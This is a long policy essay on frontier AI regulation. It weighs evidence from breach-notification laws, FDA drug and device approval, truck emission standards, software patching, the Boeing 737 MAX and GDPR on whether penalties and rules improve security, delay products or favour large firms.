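Anthropic backed SB 53 and praised its exemptions for smaller companies. Self-interest could explain that support, since the law costs Anthropic little and holds its main rivals to similar rules, but so could a sincere concern about catastrophic risk, equally well. Anthropic would have had less reason to welcome the exemptions if it had wanted only to burden small competitors.

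The division in Europe doesn't simply follow company size either. In 2023, according to The Future Society, start-ups and smaller businesses were among those that objected to exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act. Businesses that build on someone else's model have reason to want assurances about it. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that when the EU published its code of practice in 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and the much smaller Mistral said they would follow it, while Meta refused. Agreeing to the code doesn't mean a company supports the law, which binds all four either way. EU officials said following the code could lower administrative costs, a saving that probably matters more to Mistral than to Meta.

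## Whether penalties have improved security in other industries

Governments have penalised companies over security for much longer in other industries than in AI, so economists have had time to measure the results. They have asked whether companies spent more on security and whether security improved. The answers can differ, since a company can buy ineffective protection, and thefts can fall because potential victims have become more careful.

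Most of the evidence comes from breach-notification laws, which require companies to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data without permission. California enacted the first in 2002, and every other state followed by 2018. These laws are closer to the frontier AI laws of California and New York than to the European one, because they punish companies for failing to disclose a breach rather than for having weak defences.

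Fines under state data breach disclosure laws are often small. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) lists maximums of $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida, while many states set no maximum. Legislators expected most of the pressure on companies to come from notification costs, lawsuits and lost customers.

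### Whether companies spent more

Companies rarely publish what they spend on security, so Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, looked at the age of the software that runs their websites, which is visible from outside. New versions regularly fix security flaws, so a company that keeps an old version leaves known flaws unfixed. New versions of Apache, the most widely used program at the time, were free, but someone had to install them, and an update could break the website.

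Murciano-Goroff compared businesses in California that used Apache web server software with those in other states, before and after California's breach notification law. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that stores copies of websites, had recorded which version of Apache each site used. The sample covered businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, grocery shops and nursing homes, because a restaurant in Ohio would have had few Californians to notify.

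After the law, the Californian companies used software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. The software was on average more than 19 months old, so this was an improvement of 1.7%. The version number was hidden in about a tenth of the observations, and if all of those companies had the latest version, the improvement would be 2.7%. Users of Microsoft's server software showed no significant change, but the data for that software recorded only major new versions.

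Murciano-Goroff also reports a stronger effect at companies with more than 250 employees, but the figures are inconsistent. They imply that software became about 0.5 months newer at smaller companies and 1.5 months newer at larger ones, yet the average across all companies is 0.33 months, which is lower than both. The figures would be consistent if a minus sign in the results were a misprint, but then software at the larger companies would have become older.

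The main weakness of the comparison is that California was the only state with such a law at the time. Anything else that made Californian companies update their software in those years would look like an effect of the law.

Some companies invested in security to qualify for a legal exemption. Many breach laws excuse a company from notifying anyone if the lost data was encrypted, and so unreadable without a key. Murciano-Goroff reports that Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found hospitals in states with such exemptions invested more in encryption. This helped the hospitals avoid the duty to notify, but it also protected patients.

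Companies can also prepare for a breach without doing anything to prevent one. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that American companies held more cash after their states passed breach laws. Cash helps a company survive the lawsuits and lost sales that follow a breach. Companies that had suffered a breach also cut their investment, so a penalty imposed after a breach may leave less money for security improvements.

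Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo found that companies did not hurry to install a software update when its maker disclosed that it fixed a severe flaw. Companies that hosted their websites on cloud platforms updated sooner, and those with complicated websites took longer. If a public warning about a severe flaw doesn't change a company's routine, a small expected fine may not either.

Warning companies directly about their weaknesses may improve security more than penalties do. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) cites an experiment-like study by Zhuang and colleagues in which companies improved their security after learning that they were vulnerable.

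### Whether security improved

Making software ten days newer probably prevented very few attacks. Using data from 2005 to 2018, Murciano-Goroff found that companies with older Apache software were more likely to suffer a publicly reported hack, with odds about 12% higher for each doubling of the software's age. At that rate, software that is 2.7% newer would lower the odds by less than half a percent. This may overstate the benefit, since companies that neglect updates probably neglect other precautions.

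Romanosky and colleagues measured the harm to consumers instead. They used identity-theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 to compare states that had adopted a breach law with states that had not yet adopted one, controlling for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. Adopting a law reduced reported identity theft by 5.7%, or by 6.1% in the journal version of the paper.

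The result is less solid than it looks from a single figure. When the study measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of the percentage change, it found a reduction of about 4%, which was only marginally significant. An earlier version had found no significant effect. A trade journal took that finding as proof that the laws didn't work, and the blog post *Please read more carefully* rightly objected that the data might have been too poor to show an effect.

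Identity theft can also fall without companies improving their security, because people who receive a breach notice can freeze their credit or close an account before a thief uses it. But many did nothing. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took up free credit monitoring, and in a separate survey 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored the notices.

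The size of the effect is also puzzling. Romanosky and colleagues estimate that no more than about 35% of known identity thefts begin with a corporate breach. If the laws affected only those thefts, a 5.7% fall in all identity thefts means that breach-related thefts fell by at least 16%. That is hard to reconcile with software that was only ten days newer, unless companies made much larger improvements elsewhere or the estimate includes the effect of something besides the laws.

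The longest study, Vaaler and Greenwood's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches* (2023), found that the laws had no lasting effect. It compared the states from 2005 to 2019, using a public database of more than 9,000 breaches. Neither the number of breaches nor the number of stolen records changed significantly after a state adopted a law. The study also found a significant fall in identity theft up to 2010, as Romanosky and colleagues had, but none over the full 15 years.

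Vaaler and Greenwood describe their result as a precise estimate of no effect, which overstates its precision. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for each estimate. All the intervals except the one for identity theft are calculated from the standard errors in the papers.

| What the study measured | Estimated change after a law | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Age of server software (Murciano-Goroff) | −1.7% | −3.0% to −0.4% |
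| Reported identity theft, 2002–2009 (Romanosky and colleagues) | −5.7% | −9.8% to −1.7% |
| Number of breaches, 2005–2019 (Vaaler and Greenwood) | −4% | −24% to +21% |
| Number of stolen records, 2005–2019 (Vaaler and Greenwood) | +16% | −71% to +356% |

The laws probably did not halve the number of breaches, but they could have prevented one in ten without the study detecting it. The estimated effect on stolen records is too imprecise to rule out much.

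A law that requires companies to report breaches reveals more of them, so the number of known breaches can rise even while security improves. For that reason, Romanosky and colleagues did not count breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood allowed for nationwide trends in reporting and found similar results for different kinds of companies and breaches, but they could not observe unreported breaches.

In both studies, it is also hard to identify companies that the laws did not affect, because a breach law protects a state's residents wherever the company is located. Once California had its law, a national retailer based in Texas had to notify its Californian customers, and it is unlikely to have built better defences for them alone. If the laws also led companies in states without one to improve their security, a comparison between states understates the effect.

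### What hospitals got for their money

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security investments that hospitals made before a breach with those made in response to one. The early investments were associated with fewer security failures and were more cost-effective. The study covered 2,386 American hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's summary of it, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* (2013).

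Hospitals that invest early may simply have better managers, who would have prevented more breaches anyway. But if early investment itself prevents more breaches than later investment, a fine after a breach pushes the offender into the less effective kind of spending. The fine does more good if it persuades other companies to invest before they have a breach.

Complying with security rules may not make an organisation more secure. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a separate analysis of 243 hospitals, found that compliance had no effect on actual security in hospitals whose security operations were already mature. The study measured compliance as hospitals perceived it, so some may have overrated their own. Still, a penalty could raise compliance at an organisation with mature security operations without making it any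 safer.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals had fewer breaches when they built security more deeply into their everyday computing routines, but the benefits took time to appear. A hospital that buys a program without changing its routines misses most of the protection. An evaluation a year after a new law might therefore find higher spending but no improvement, even if security would improve later.

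### Whether size, likelihood or publicity matters most

Breach laws rely heavily on publicity, on the theory that customers will leave a company that loses their data. Hydari and colleagues tested that theory at Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement retailer. In September 2014 the public learned that criminals had stolen 56 million of its customers' payment card numbers.

The researchers used debit-card sales from the 20 weeks around the disclosure to compare 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business, but the estimated effects on sales and visits were both close to zero.

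The comparison covers one company over a short period. It would miss customers who avoided Home Depot whether or not a Lowe's was nearby. It could also have missed a difference of up to about 5% in visits, and a considerably larger one in sales, but a mass departure of customers would have shown up.

Investors don't seem to punish companies for long either. Romanosky and colleagues cite an analysis in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. TJX, which owns T.J. Maxx, reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records. A year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

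Publicity has worked better where people could easily compare companies and act on what they learned. Romanosky and colleagues describe a study by Jin and Leslie in which restaurants that had to disclose their hygiene ratings became cleaner, and fewer people fell ill from their food. Diners can read a rating before choosing a restaurant, whereas shoppers learn of a breach after it has happened and can't tell whether another shop protects its data better.

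Pollution is a similar case. Since the late 1980s, American factories that release large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report those releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. Romanosky and colleagues recount that the first disclosure cut the average company's share price by 0.3%, and that the companies whose shares fell most later reduced their emissions the most. Those companies may also have had the most pollution that was cheap to remove, so the fall in their shares may not have caused all of the reduction.

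There is less evidence that harsher laws work better. Romanosky and colleagues classed some breach laws as stricter because they had a lower threshold for notification, covered more organisations and let individuals sue. These laws reduced identity theft no more than the others did. Vaaler and Greenwood likewise found no effect on breaches from laws that let individuals sue. Neither comparison is much evidence about the effect of billion-dollar fines, because no breach law in these studies carried a penalty close to that size.

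A high penalty can also discourage companies from disclosing breaches. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) notes that oversight may be needed to make companies comply. According to Murciano-Goroff, the paper found that laws capping the civil penalty were more effective at lowering identity theft, possibly because a company facing a limited penalty is more willing to tell its customers promptly. But a cap also gives the company less reason to prevent the breach. A legislature can ease this conflict by punishing concealment much more severely than the breach itself.

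The most promising result comes from *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work* (Kesari, 2022), which found that requiring companies to notify state regulators of a breach reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. The basic duty to tell consumers and the right to sue each had only a small effect. The paper compared the provisions of different states' laws using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission since 2000. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a combination of other states that had a similar history.

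A regulator that receives notices can see which companies keep losing data and can investigate them, which makes a penalty more likely. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because states that want their regulators notified may also enforce their laws more actively in other ways.

Kesari also found that laws without an exception for low-risk breaches increased reports of identity theft by 4%, possibly because people who receive many notices about low-risk breaches stop reading them. A state office that receives reports from a few AI developers is less likely to be overwhelmed, so the finding is a weaker argument against broad incident reporting for frontier models.

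The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for making penalties more likely than for making them larger, and the effect of publicity seems to depend on whether its audience can act on it. But a notification law alone can't make a penalty likely. The Kansas City Fed points out that a company with weak security may not notice a breach, and Vaaler and Greenwood cite research by Nieuwesteeg, which found that companies reported more breaches after the laws but that the overall rate of reporting remained extremely low. The essay *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* accordingly argues that disclosure rules should be part of broader security regulation.

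### Regimes with inspectors

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

Case studies suggest that effective security regulation needs four things: an overseer with enough authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to check compliance; and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. Because the evidence comes from case studies, it doesn't show how much a larger fine or an additional inspection would improve security.

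By that standard, the European rules lack enough staff and clear requirements, while California's law lacks routine inspections and lets the developer set most of the requirements.

Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance systems for AI developers and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation. They rate each one by its likely results.

| Approach | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
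|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. For the first approach, Mitch and colleagues propose a new institute in the Department of Commerce. It would sort developers by risk, approve their security plans, inspect their premises and run penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in. A developer that fell short would first be required to fix the problem, then face rising penalties, and finally a suspension of its operations. The institute would publish the names of developers that failed to comply.

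Under the second approach, a developer would lose permission to sell to federal agencies if it stopped meeting the standards. That threat might deter a company with large government contracts more than a $1 million fine would, but a developer that didn't want federal business could ignore it. The government would also have to keep the standards modest enough that developers still wanted to take part.

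An industry body would have a similar problem. Its members would understand the technology and might follow rules they had helped to write, but they could leave if the rules became too demanding. Its main sanction would be to withdraw a member's certificate. Home Depot's experience gives little reason to think that customers would punish a developer for losing one, although large business customers might require the certificate in their contracts.

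### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

Regulators could achieve a high chance of detecting violations at lower cost among frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. A competent team could visit a dozen developers every year, whereas no government could regularly inspect the hundreds of thousands of companies that hold personal data. If one developer were fined, the others would also hear of it at once and could learn from it what the regulator expects.

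But bad publicity may give AI developers even less incentive to improve security than it gives retailers. Home Depot's customers came back even though they were the victims of its breach. If a thief copies a model's weights, customers can go on using the model. They would have a stronger reason to leave if the same weakness exposed their data.

Frontier developers also face more capable attackers. Installing updates protects against criminals who exploit known flaws, but an intelligence service can use flaws nobody else knows about, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before it arrives. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which security spending reduced breaches at organisations that relied little on digital technology but increased them at those that relied on it heavily. The suggested reason is that sophisticated hackers take heavy security spending as a sign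 of something worth stealing.

The same effect is less likely at a frontier developer, because foreign governments already know that its models are valuable. But the developer has to spend on defences that can stop a state, which cost far more than maintaining a web server. Mitch and colleagues think government-enforced standards have the best chance of achieving this. Still, fines can't achieve the highest level of security for weights if, as RAND judged earlier, it isn't yet possible.

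It is also less clear what a frontier developer should do. A company could see that its server software was out of date, and a hospital could find out whether encryption would exempt it from notifying patients, but no measure for protecting model weights is as simple as installing a software update. A developer that fears a fine may therefore concentrate on what an inspector can easily check. The experience of hospitals with mature security operations is a warning, because leading developers probably resemble them more than they resemble a restaurant with an old website.

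It is hard to measure whether penalties prevent extreme losses, because such losses are rare. Researchers could study data breach laws because identity theft happens hundreds of thousands of times a year. If ten frontier developers each had a 2% chance a year of losing their most dangerous model to a thief, there would be one theft every five years on average. A law that halved the risk would reduce this to one every ten years, and distinguishing that improvement from luck would take many decades of records.

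A regulator can't wait that long to find out whether its fines work. It could find out much sooner from penetration tests, because a team can attempt the same kind of break-in every year and see whether it is getting harder.

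## Whether rules delayed or hastened products in other industries

A rule's effect on release dates is easier to measure than its effect on rare disasters, because companies announce launches and report sales. Most rules that economists have studied keep a product off the market until it complies, so they are more like the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model than like a fine.

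### Approval before sale

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in the United States had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had at most 180 days to reject it as unsafe. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by removing the time limit, requiring companies to prove that a medicine worked, and letting the FDA regulate how they tested it on patients.

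Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted how many medicines with a new active ingredient reached the American market. Companies launched an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%.

Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the new law by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. The equation predicts launches from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of such medicines already available. Extended past 1962, it gives about 41 launches a year, roughly 25 more than actually occurred.

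Fifteen years of data are not much to base such a forecast on. Launches had also been falling before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. In the equation, market conditions account for that earlier fall, but the equation can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed around 1962, such as companies' alarm over thalidomide.

A comparison with Britain helps separate the law's effect from that of alarm over thalidomide, because the drug was on sale there and presumably caused at least as much alarm. American companies launched 13% more new medicines than British ones in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the law's effect, since British companies also sold in America and would have dropped some medicines because of the American rules.

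These figures count launches and don't directly measure delays. If the law had only delayed every medicine by three years, launches would have fallen for three years and then recovered as the late ones arrived. But they averaged 17 a year in 1963–66 and 15.3 in 1967–70, so either companies abandoned many medicines or the delays kept growing. The delays did grow, since developing a medicine took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by the mid-1970s, but companies probably abandoned many medicines too.

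The medicines that did appear may have been somewhat better. Peltzman used evaluations by the American Medical Association to classify 174 medicines. Of those introduced in 1960–62, 20% were ineffective, unproven or worse value than an alternative, compared with about 10% of those introduced in 1964–70. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Peltzman thought the improvement fell far short of making up for the useful medicines that patients lost, and estimated the net cost to them as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

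That estimate leaves out unusually harmful medicines, such as thalidomide, and unusually beneficial ones. Peltzman analysed these separately and concluded that including them would raise the cost further. This analysis matters more for AI than the main estimate because the frontier laws mainly address rare catastrophes.

The harm from a delay also depends on how urgently people need the product. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

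In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2016) compared the first medical device of a new type with the devices that followed it. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

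Reviews became shorter once the FDA had published guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the pioneers' longer wait came from companies and reviewers working out what the FDA would require. The novelty of the pioneers' technology had little to do with the delay.

Small medical technology companies were less likely to enter a market first. Stern estimated that the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

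In Europe, manufacturers have complained for years that stricter medical device rules delay their products and discourage new ones. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the evidence for this consisted largely of companies' own reports until 2026, when researchers modelled one way the rules could have this effect. A patent runs from the day a company files for it, so a longer review leaves less time to sell the device without imitators. The researchers estimate that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%.

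Frontier developers depend less on patents, but they also have limited time to profit from a new product. If a rival overtakes a model within a year, a 7.2-month delay uses up more than half of the model's time in the lead.

### Deadlines for the reviewer

Congress removed its time limit on drug reviews, then set new limits thirty years later. Companies began paying fees to the FDA in 1992, and the agency agreed to target dates for its decisions. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, and on priority drugs within six.

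That year the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, rejected the conclusion, and the agency found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter acknowledged mistakes, said the FDA's records also contained errors, and stood by the result.

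In the corrected data, about 13 of 88 drugs (15%) approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a severe safety problem. With so few cases, chance could have shifted this rate considerably, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 24%.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more detailed data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that FDA decisions piled up just before deadlines, and again linked these last-minute approvals to more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Two of these critics had also written the FDA's 2008 reply, so they had a stake in the dispute but knew the agency's records well.

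The bunching is almost certain, but its effect on safety is much less so. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs with the most ambiguous evidence, and those drugs could cause more safety problems later even if nobody rushed the reviews.

The 45-day limit on provisional orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act would put the Secretary of Commerce in a similar position. If the evidence was still unclear on day 44, the Secretary would risk letting a dangerous model go ahead or blocking a safe one.

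### Buying ahead of a rule

The clearest evidence that a rule can hasten sales comes from heavy trucks. American emission standards apply to new engines, so a haulage company can avoid the cost of a stricter standard by buying a truck before the standard takes effect and running it for many years with the older engine.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) studied truck sales around the environmental standard that began in 2007 in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*. Sales rose sharply just before the standard took effect and then fell by a matching amount, a shift of about 31,000 vehicles. Buyers had mostly changed the timing of their purchases rather than the number of trucks they bought.

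An earlier diesel standard had a similar effect. Lam and Bausell (2007) used production figures from 1992 to 2003 and found that factories in the United States and Canada made 20–23% more heavy trucks in the six months before that standard took effect. They thought buyers might have been avoiding the price of the new engines and other uncertainties.

Estimates of the 2007 rush vary widely. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reports industry analysts' estimate of about 55,000 trucks. The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) cites a consultancy's survey that found 104,077. Truck dealers have an interest in showing that strict standards disrupt sales.

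The environmental consultancy ERM, by contrast, found no sign of early buying before any of four standards between 2004 and 2014, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022). The article also reports that an analyst at ACT Research, which studies the truck market, called this nonsense. Truck sales rise and fall with the economy, so each estimate of early buying depends on an assumption about what sales would otherwise have been. ERM's conclusion is hard to accept because two academic analyses of different standards found early buying.

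Early buying can mislead anyone who later evaluates the rule. Suppose dealers normally sell 20,000 trucks a month, and 5,000 buyers purchase a month early to avoid the rule. Sales rise to 25,000 in the month before it takes effect and fall to 15,000 in the month after. Comparing the two months shows a 40% drop, though the rule has not reduced total sales. Comparing AI releases just before and just after August 2025, when the European duties began, could mislead in the same way.

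Article 111 of the AI Act contains a similar exemption. But frontier developers had less reason to hurry because they soon replace their models, while a truck keeps its old engine for many years.

### Releasing first and repairing later

Software companies face no approval process for most products and can repair them after selling them. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) model how this affects release dates. Writing a patch, an update that repairs a fault, costs about the same however many customers install it. Delaying a release costs more the larger the market, so a company with a large market has more reason to release early and patch later.

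In a hypothetical example, another month of testing would find a fault that would otherwise cost $1 million to patch. The company earns $2 per customer each month and loses $0.50 per customer in goodwill if the fault appears after release. The table compares the cost of waiting with the cost of releasing immediately.

| Customers | Cost of waiting a month | Cost of releasing now and patching | Cheaper choice |
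|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.2 million | $1.05 million | Wait |
| 1 million | $2 million | $1.5 million | Release |
| 10 million | $20 million | $6 million | Release |

Early release is not necessarily bad for customers. In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society, because it ignores part of what customers gain from having the product sooner. With two competitors, the firm with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would and with more faults, but it also spends more on repairing them.

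The argument for repairing faults after release applies to AI models if the faults can be repaired. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once. *Patching the Cloud* points out that a company hosting its own software also bears more of the cost of faults than one whose customers run it themselves, which gives it some reason to be careful. But a developer can't recall stolen weights or undo an attack that its model has already helped someone carry out. Repairing later therefore offers no saving for the severe harms that the frontier laws address.

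Publicly disclosing a security flaw can hasten its repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from two organisations that collect reports of such flaws. Disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Software makers also patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones.

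That result depends on how one adjusts for differences between flaws. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws in the study's data stayed unrepaired, and the unadjusted comparison appeared to contradict the claim that disclosure makes companies fix flaws faster. It could mislead if the flaws that became public were harder to fix, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 29 days.

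Disclosing a flaw also informs attackers, who can exploit it until customers install the patch. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that customers are often slow to do so. A public report of a weakness in an AI developer's defences carries the same risk, though the developer can usually fix its own systems without waiting for anyone else.

Competition speeds up repairs as well as releases. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of software makers and found that a company patched faster when its rivals' products had the same flaw. A race among AI developers to release early might therefore also lead them to fix flaws faster, which would partly make up for less testing before release.

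### Lighter approval with lawsuits kept in place

A regulator could also relax its checks before release and rely more on lawsuits afterwards. The FDA has in effect tried this by moving some established types of medical device into a lower-risk class, where a company needs less evidence to sell a new version.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to a less strict regulatory class with types it did not move. After a move, companies produced more and better new devices of that type. The increase was largest among small companies and those with little experience of regulation. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell.

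Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably increase. For some types of device they fell, which Rogers attributes to a greater risk of lawsuits. Under American law, full FDA approval of a high-risk device protects its maker from many claims in state courts. A maker that no longer needs that approval releases its product sooner but loses this protection, so it faces greater liability if the product injures someone.

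The FDA relaxed the rules for device types it already understood, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of removing checks on something new. The approach also depends on courts being able to link an injury to the company that caused it. A patient's family can usually identify the maker of a faulty heart valve, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, or which company developed it.

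### The Boeing 737 MAX

Requiring approval before sale can give a company a reason to conceal information, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus announced a version of its A320 airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing responded in 2011 by putting larger engines on its 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. Airlines could also save money if pilots of the older 737 could fly the new one with little extra training.

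The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. At first MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, such as those just after take-off.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve Boeing's 737 MAX and decide how much new training pilots needed. A requirement for simulator training would have made the MAX more expensive to adopt. A House of Representatives investigation found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $150 million.

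According to the Justice Department's January 2021 agreement with Boeing, two of the company's technical pilots learned in 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speeds but did not tell the FAA group responsible for training. The group left MCAS out of its final report and required only a computer-based course. U.S. airlines' pilot manuals also omitted MCAS.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS responded to a faulty sensor, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

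Boeing accepted the Justice Department's account of what its employees had done. A jury acquitted the only pilot the department prosecuted, so it remains disputed who at Boeing knew what. But Boeing clearly had an incentive to play down MCAS under its contract with Southwest.

The table compares the fine with Boeing's gains and losses.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Boeing's estimate of what simulator training would have cost it | $243.6 million |
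| Criminal fine under the 2021 agreement | $243.6 million |
| Compensation to airlines and victims' families under the same agreement | About $2.3 billion |
| Boeing's estimate in January 2020 of the cost of the grounding | More than $18 billion |

The Justice Department based Boeing's $243.6 million fine on what the company had saved, so the two amounts were equal. If the chance of being caught was one in ten, the fine would have had to exceed $2.4 billion to outweigh the saving. The fine was less than a day's revenue for Boeing, which took in about $101 billion in 2018. The European ceiling of 3% of revenue would have allowed a fine of about $3 billion. After the department found that Boeing had broken the first agreement, a second agreement in 2025 added another $243.6 million.

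The grounding cost Boeing more than 70 times as much as the first fine. It is the strongest example here of an order hurting a company far more than a financial penalty, but the prospect of a grounding did not prevent the concealment. Boeing's employees may not have expected a crash, which would fit Guerreiro and colleagues' argument that an optimistic company underweights penalties that come only after an accident.

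AI regulators depend on developers' own accounts at least as heavily as the FAA depended on Boeing's. If a developer's framework requires costly safeguards once the developer finds that a model has certain abilities, the developer has much the same reason to play down those abilities as Boeing had to play down MCAS. The Commission can check a developer's account by evaluating the model itself, but SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

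### Which of these features AI rules share

Delays were associated with rules that required a regulator's consent before sale, particularly when companies did not know what evidence the regulator would accept. Products came sooner when buyers could avoid a rule by acting before a set date, or when sellers could fix faults later. Deadlines shortened reviews, possibly making products less safe.

| Feature | Effect on timing elsewhere | Closest match in AI rules |
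|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Fewer and later medicines; long waits for new devices | None in the EU, California or New York |
| Unclear requirements during a review | Longer waits for the first device of a type | "Adequate" cybersecurity under the AI Act, but with no compulsory review |
| Deadline for the regulator | Faster decisions, bunched before the deadline | The 45-day provisional order in the FRONTIER Act |
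| Exemption before a cut-off date | Truck purchases moved forward | Article 111 of the AI Act |
| Repair allowed after release | Earlier release, with more faults | Updates to a model already on sale, under all three laws |
| Removal from the market | The 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months | Commission orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The American state laws do not require approval before release, so the drug figures are a poor basis for predicting that such a law will cut the number of new models by more than half.

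In practice, the European rules could work more like an approval requirement. If the Commission regularly asked for information before major releases, a cautious developer might delay release until the questions stopped, even though the law doesn't require it to wait. Stern's finding suggests that this delay would be longest for the first model with a new kind of dangerous capability, and that the Commission could shorten it by publishing what evidence it expects.

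## Whether rules favoured large firms in other industries

If fixed costs favour incumbents, small companies should spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance than large ones do, and large companies should gain market share once a rule takes effect. Economists who have looked for these effects in rules on privacy, medicines, financial reporting and employment have found unequal costs more often than lasting gains for large companies.

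### Privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. It applies to companies of every size that serve people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, and is set in the same way as the AI Act's. The duties are similarly open-ended, since companies must take "appropriate" measures to protect data but have to work out for themselves what those are.

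Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. They loaded more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018 and recorded which vendors each site used. Their visits appeared to come from France. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site used about 12.5 vendors, down from 14.5.

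Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and four equal companies score 2,500 (4 × 25²). The index for web vendors rose from 146 to 171. Both figures are low, partly because the calculation counts Google's services as separate vendors.

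Google and Facebook account for the whole increase, since the index falls by 6% without their services. Fewer sites used Google or Facebook after the law, but their rivals lost more sites. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

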